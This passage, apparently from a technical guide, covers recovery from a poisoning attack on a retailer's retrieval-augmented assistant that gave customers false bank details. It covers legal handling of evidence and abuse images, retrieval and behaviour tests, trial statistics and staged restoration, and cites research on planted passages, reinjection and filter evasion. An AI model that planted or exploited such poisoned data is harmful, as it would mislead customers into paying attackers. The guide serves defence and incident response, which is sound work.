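2. He submitted the candidates' addresses to PhotoDNA, a matching service from Microsoft. It computes a perceptual hash of each image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images, which authorised bodies maintain.
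3. He used the embeddings of the matches to find entries with similar images, which might be abuse images that no list yet contained.
4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has the authority and trained staff to do so, checked material that the researchers could not lawfully examine.

This method finds mostly known images, and only those whose addresses still work, so the true number was probably higher. Perceptual hashes are worth their drawbacks here because the main task is to recognise altered copies of known images.

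LAION withdrew the dataset within days of the report. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its list with hashes of links and images supplied by partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, the UK's hotline for such material, and the Canadian centre. Using hashes let LAION remove the links without receiving any images. The 2,236 links include Stanford's 1,008 validated entries. The total is lower than Thiel's 3,226 suspected entries, probably because many of those were never confirmed.

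Reissuing the list couldn't remove the old copies that people had already downloaded, the pictures they had fetched with them, or the models trained on the old list. People who have an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete anything the new version leaves out.

A record of hashes and metadata is the right choice for evidence of this kind, although it was inadequate for the retailer's refund pages. A developer can keep the dataset's version, the entry's position, the hash, the date of the match and the report's reference number, while the authorities keep the image.

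### Reporting abuse images, and testing for them

Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The provider must then preserve the contents of its report for one year, and may keep them longer to help combat online child exploitation. Before Congress changed the law in 2024, the period was 90 days, which often ran out before investigators got to the case. The provider must store the material securely and limit the number of staff who can access it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time.

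Section 2258A doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, and it applies only to companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public. A company that finds an image in a training set it downloaded may not qualify, in which case it can't rely on the section as permission to keep anything. Section 2252A gives a defence to someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police without letting anyone else see them. A training set could easily contain three or more.

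The safe procedure is for staff to stop all jobs that read the files, block access and write down the location without opening or copying anything. A lawyer then contacts the police or the national hotline, which decides what happens to the files. The company should mention its snapshots and backups in that first call, because they may contain the same images.

The same problem affects developers who want to check whether a model can generate abuse images, because a successful test produces one. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate such material, including general-purpose generators whose providers haven't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The European Union lists data cleaning among the possible precautions, so a record of how a developer searched its training set may become part of its defence. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without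 right" defence, which can cover testing a system for compliance, according to the law's introduction. Before testing, a developer has to check whether its country recognises this defence.

In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill for the same purpose. It was designed to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies to test models under strict conditions. A developer without that authorisation can't rely on good intentions as a defence. Permission to test what a model generates also doesn't allow a developer to keep abuse images found in its training data.

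### Using the evidence in a US court

If the retailer sues the supplier in a US federal court, it first has to show that its 12 chunks are what it claims. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let it do this with a written certificate instead of the engineer's testimony. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and requires a qualified person to certify that a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, showed that the copy matches the original. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the assistant's answer log, and requires a certificate that the system produces accurate results.

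Before the trial, the retailer must give the supplier reasonable written notice and let it inspect the records and certificates. The certificates establish only that the records are authentic. The supplier can still argue that the records are irrelevant, or that somebody altered the chunks before the engineer hashed them. The retailer can use the chain of custody to answer the second argument.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) deals with electronic evidence that a party has lost. A judge works through these questions:

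1. Should the company have kept the data because it was already in litigation or should have expected it?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the data or replace it from another source?
4. If all three answers are yes, did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the company intend to deprive the other side of the evidence?

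If the loss harmed the other side but the company did not intend to deprive it of the data, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. If the company did intend this, the judge may impose severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company or deciding the case against it.

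The third question favours the retailer's method, because engineers who have a verified copy of the 12 chunks can delete the originals from the live index without losing anything they can't restore. The first question is harder because it is unclear when litigation becomes foreseeable. The retailer should assume that this happened with the first complaint about missing money, and suspend log rotation that day. If an engineer carelessly lets the logs expire, the company could face the milder measures, but an executive who orders their deletion to hide what happened risks the severe ones and possibly prosecution for obstructing an investigation.

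Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence may also affect evidence that AI tools produce. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. If the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the machine's output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal still has to pass several bodies, including the Supreme Court and Congress, so it can't take effect before 1 December 2027.

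The rule would matter for the language model that judged which chunks caused the false answers. Based on the figures from the traceback, nearly half of its flags on the supplier feed could be wrong, so a list of flagged chunks would be poor evidence even under the present rules. The retailer would do better to present a plain text search for the account number, the finance department's list of genuine accounts, and a rerun of the customer's question with and without the chunks. It would also do better to have someone who understands the system explain the rerun in court.

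### Who decides what to keep

The people in the last column make the decision, but they depend on the engineers to tell them what data exists and where the copies are.

| Situation | What the company must keep | What must go | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in a high-risk AI system in the EU | The data, logs, settings and model versions needed to establish the cause | The harmful record, from live use, with notice to the authorities before any change that could obscure the cause | The provider, though the authorities can order measures |
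| Erasure request for a conversation needed in a legal claim | That conversation, in restricted storage | Copies in training sets, agent memories and anywhere else the claim doesn't require them | The company's lawyer, then the regulator or a court if the customer complains |
| Erasure request for an unrelated conversation | A record of how the company handled the request | The conversation, including the copy in the snapshot | The same people |
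| US litigation under way or expected | Everything relevant, including data that scheduled jobs would delete | Nothing relevant, except duplicates of a verified copy | The company's lawyer, then the judge if the parties disagree |
| Court order that conflicts with a privacy law | What the order covers, stored separately | Whatever the order leaves out and the privacy law requires the company to erase | The judge, after hearing the company's objections |
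| Suspected child sexual abuse images | For US online service providers, the contents of the report for one year; for others, only what the authorities instruct | Every other copy, as the authorities direct | The police or the national hotline, through the company's lawyer |

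## Testing the quarantine and restoring service

The retailer has copied the 12 poisoned chunks to its quarantine store and rebuilt its search indexes without them, and the assistant now gives a test customer the right account number. Even with that correct answer, a filter could be hiding a chunk that is still in an index, or the quarantined copy could be useless as evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring deletion separately from task success, because a deleted fact can still influence the answer to a task that succeeds. The engineers therefore test retrieval, behaviour and evidence separately.

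### Testing retrieval

The engineers should first try each test on an isolated copy of the snapshot, where it ought to find the poison. If it finds nothing there, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong encoder, a clean result from the live system doesn't show that the poison is gone.

They then replay the roughly 1,650 refund questions that customers asked between the delivery and the block, along with paraphrases, through every route to the data: the assistant, the call-centre search tool, the refund agent, the keyword index and each replica. Software checks the returned identifiers against the manifest. It should also compare text hashes, because a re-uploaded page gets a new identifier. Some paraphrases should avoid the obvious words, as in "where do I send back the extra money?" Ding and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten information came back when a question used another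 name for it or required combining several facts.

Asking the assistant questions can miss a poisoned chunk that ranks sixth, because the assistant uses only the top 5. Searching with the poisoned chunks' own stored embeddings is more sensitive. Nothing is more similar to an embedding than itself, so a chunk that is still in the index should come back first. Checking for 12 chunks on 3 replicas takes 36 searches. Approximate search occasionally misses a match, so the engineers should also compare the 12 embeddings with every stored one, which takes about 2.4 million comparisons per replica. A person should read any very similar chunk that isn't on the list, because it may be a reworded copy or the genuine refund page.

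Engineers need to run each search twice on an isolated copy of the new index, once with the read-time filter on and once with it off. If they test only with the filter on, they won't notice a leftover chunk until the filter fails. An empty result proves only that the search didn't return the chunk, which may still be on disk.

The test fails if retrieval returns any listed chunk, even if the assistant answers correctly. *Architecture Matters* (2026) records separately whether a system retrieved poison and whether the poison misled it. One leftover chunk can do harm, and the retailer can't rely on genuine pages to counteract it. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a single planted passage reproduced most of the successful attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the system retrieved and cited a lone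 planted passage in all 225 poisoned trials.

Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, describes a stricter test for GraphRAG, a type of RAG that also stores links between the people, things and facts in its documents. Allu deleted a random 10% of the documents, asked every question again, and compared the remaining store with one built from scratch from the surviving documents. Allu's own system matched exactly. A competitor, HippoRAG 2, also matched on those documents, but on a collection full of near-identical names it had 565 fewer links than a fresh build. Passing on one collection is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass on another. Of the 17 open-source GraphRAG frameworks Allu reviewed, 5 could delete a document, and none documented or tested whether the result matched a store that had never held it.

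The retailer can run a simple version by comparing text hashes. The new index should contain exactly the other 199,988 chunks from the snapshot, so the comparison also shows any good pages the clean-up lost. When Allu's software deletes a document, it also deletes the query log lines that cite it, and other products may do the same. Deleting those lines suits a privacy request but would destroy the retailer's evidence if nobody had exported the log.

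### Testing behaviour

Before the block, 24 of every 30 refund questions got false bank details. The engineers put the same questions to the poisoned snapshot and the repaired system, and count the answers that give the false number. A control system that never held the supplier's false pages makes the result easier to interpret, as it did for Saleh and colleagues. The retailer can build one from a snapshot made before 12 September. If the repaired system gives the false number and the control doesn't, a copy of the false pages has survived. If both give a wrong number, the cause is something else, perhaps an outdated page of the retailer's own.

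Each question needs more than one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of its setups 10 times, and the scores varied between identical runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 such runs produced 80 different texts. Many differences are harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), one model wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same program at temperature 0, and all of them were correct. The engineers should therefore compare the account numbers in the answers rather than the wording.

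They should also test at the temperature the model uses with customers. Suppose the model still gives customers the false number 10% of the time. The false number may never appear in a test at temperature 0, because the model then almost always picks the most likely option.

Scoring can also miss failures. Saleh and colleagues found replies that contained the secret but counted as clean because the scoring software checked a different field. The retailer should search the raw output for the false number, ignoring spaces and dashes. If it uses a language model as a judge, a person should read any answers the model can't classify. In one setting in *Prevented is Not Protected*, the judge classified 2 of 100 answers as endorsing the attacker's claim and couldn't classify 9 more. Even if its other verdicts were right, the true rate could be from 2% to 11%.

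Direct questions are the least reliable as a test when the data was in an agent's memory. In *MemCut* (2026), deleting the records that disclosed a fact reduced correct answers about it by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from the remaining records. An account number is harder to infer than a fact about someone's life, but parts of it can remain in different records. When Saleh and colleagues stored the parts of a code in separate records, with a rule for joining them, models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases, even though a search for the whole code would have found nothing.

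The engineers should therefore read the refund agent's stored entries as well as question the agent. Chen and colleagues judged repairs by what the memory contained afterwards and did not count an agent's claim to have deleted something. The engineers can then use Munirathinam's recovery score to weigh what the repair removed against what it damaged. Chen and colleagues also ran their tests on separate copies of the same poisoned memory. The retailer should do the same, because replaying an old conversation can write the false number back into memory. It also has to keep the test conversations out of the nightly training data.

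### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assistant answers 300 test questions without giving the false number. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the upper bound p is 0.0099, or about 1%. It can be approximated as 3 ÷ n. The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test, so the true rate may be much lower, or zero.

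| Independent trials, none bad | 95% upper bound | Wrong answers at that rate, with 30 refund questions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 3 an hour |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every 3.3 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | One every 33 hours |

After 300 clean trials, the retailer still can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 7 wrong answers a day. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean trials.

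The formula assumes independent trials, and near-identical replays aren't independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 questions asked 10 times each. If repeats of a question always get the same answer, 9 of every 10 trials add nothing, and the bound is 9.5%. For n trials with each question asked m times and a correlation r between repeats, the effective number of trials is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). If r = 0.5, the effective number is 300 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55, which gives a bound of about 5%. Repeats can still catch a fault that appears only occasionally, but they can't replace new questions. Customers take 100 hours to ask 3,000 refund questions, so the engineers will have to use logs from before the incident too.

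Small tests can also produce misleading trends. *RAGuard* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 10.1% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned but only 2.9% when 20% was. The paper attributes such swings to the small number of usable questions in each setting, which ranged from 33 to 190.

If the assistant fails, the engineers must not rerun the test until it passes. If 1% of the assistant's answers are bad, a batch of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no bad answers, but across five batches the chance of getting at least one such batch rises to 22%. The engineers have to trace the bad answer, fix the cause and restart the count from zero.

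### Reproducing the fault from the evidence

To test the evidence, someone who didn't collect it repeats the earlier check of the hashes and the restored snapshot, then generates answers. The isolated machine needs the encoder and the model and system prompt from the time of the incident, but no network access or tools. The first customer's question should usually produce the false account number, though the wording may differ. If this question triggers the fault four times in five, the chance of five correct answers in a row is only 0.03% (0.2⁵), so that result would suggest that the reconstruction is wrong.

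The investigator then excludes the 12 chunks and asks again. If the false number disappears, and returns when the chunks are put back, that is strong evidence that they caused it. The investigator should leave the other retrieved chunks in place throughout. In one experiment in *Prevented is Not Protected*, 7 of 27 successful attacks depended on combining a planted passage with a legitimate one, so testing the planted passages alone would have missed them.

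If the provider has retired the model, reproducing the fault exactly may be impossible. A run on another model can show that the chunks are capable of causing the fault, but the logged output is better evidence of what happened.

| What went wrong | What it probably indicates | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A live search returns a listed identifier | The removal or filter missed an index, a replica or an application | Block that route and repeat the tests on every route |
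| Listed text comes back under a new identifier | The documents have come in again | Stop the source and check what else it delivered |
| The false number appears, but no listed chunk does | A cache, an agent's memory or an unlisted record still contains it | Run another traceback |
| The restored snapshot answers correctly | The model, prompt, encoder or settings differ from the original | Compare each version with the manifest |
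| A hash doesn't match | Someone used different hashing rules, or the copy has changed | Check the rules, then the second copy and the custody log |

### Keeping the poison out

The system can pass every test and still take in the same 3 documents again later. If the supplier feed redelivers them, the new chunks will get new identifiers, and a filter that lists only the old identifiers will let them through. Suspending the feed prevents this, but the same pages could still arrive through another supplier or an employee's upload.

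When the feed resumes, software should compare each delivery with the hashes of the original files, their extracted text and the chunks. Chunk hashes alone could fail after an update that splits pages differently. Exact checks also miss small edits. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stopped an agent from saving a deleted secret again, but it missed copies with different capitals or spacing and couldn't remove anything already in memory. Near-duplicate checks catch more, but a person still has to review the matches. In an example from *GuardRAG* (2026), a similarity filter grouped five poisoned documents with four harmless ones and discarded supporting evidence along with the poisoned text.

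The best check for this attack is to hold any document with bank details that aren't on the finance team's list. This would have stopped the original pages and would also stop a complete rewrite with a new account number, but not a false phone number or web link, or an account number inside a picture that the software can't read.

Backups and caches need their own controls. A backup from 13 September contains all 12 chunks, so the restore procedure has to load the filter list and run the hash checks before the restored server answers any questions. The engineers should practise this once on an isolated machine. The cache should discard answers from an older index. To test this, the engineers ask each question twice, since the second answer may come from the cache.

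Harmless marker records can reveal a bypass without exposing customers to the poisoned data. The retailer might write a page about an invented kettle with a unique warranty code, put it in the live index and add it to the filter's list. Software then queries for the code every five minutes, and if the code comes back, the filter has failed. A second marker, with a different code, sits in the quarantine store beside the sealed evidence, and nothing outside the store should return it. The manifest must identify both markers so that investigators don't mistake them for evidence. Markers test only the routes that someone queries, and a failure can go unnoticed if a summary omits the code. They also can't replace the ingestion checks, because a filter can withhold the first marker without recognising a poisoned page that is delivered again.

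### Reopening in stages

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attempts to reproduce the attack, phased restoration, verification criteria and approval from leaders at key stages. It doesn't set a number of trials or a pass mark, and its sample playbook for poisoned tags goes from rebuilding the index straight to logging the incident, with no test between them. It also recommends quarterly discussion exercises and drills that test recovery, but doesn't report the results of any. The measured results from Allu and from Chen and colleagues come from experiments, not from companies recovering from real incidents. The retailer therefore has to choose its own thresholds, such as these:

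| Stage | How refund questions are answered | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff answer customers, while engineers test the assistant | Every test passes, and a second person has verified the evidence |
| 2 | The assistant drafts answers, and staff check each one before sending it | 300 customer questions in a row with no false details, which takes about 10 hours |
| 3 | The assistant answers directly, and software checks every account number | 3,000 more questions with no false details, which takes about 100 hours |
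| 4 | As in stage 3, with the supplier feed on and a person reviewing new pages | 30 days without a blocked answer, a marker alarm or an unexplained match |

The account check in stage 3 blocks any answer containing a number that the finance team doesn't recognise. It protects customers from this kind of error better than thousands of extra trials could, because it also blocks rare bad answers that the trials missed. A blocked answer still counts as a failure, and after any failure the retailer goes back to stage 1. A system whose mistakes could injure people would need stricter thresholds.

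Whoever approves each stage should see the test results and a list of everything the investigators can't yet explain. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the danger of deciding without knowing what the evidence contains.

The retailer can close the incident when it has met these conditions:

- It has traced every wrong answer in the log to a listed record and contacted the customers affected.
- The supplier has explained how the false pages got into its feed and fixed the weakness.
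- The engineers have restored a poisoned backup in a drill, and the controls caught all 12 chunks.
- Staff have released the innocent pages or recorded why they are still withholding them.
- A named person is responsible for the evidence, including the storage lock that expires on 13 December.

The filter list and hash checks have to stay in force after the incident closes, as long as any backup outside the quarantine store still contains the 12 chunks.
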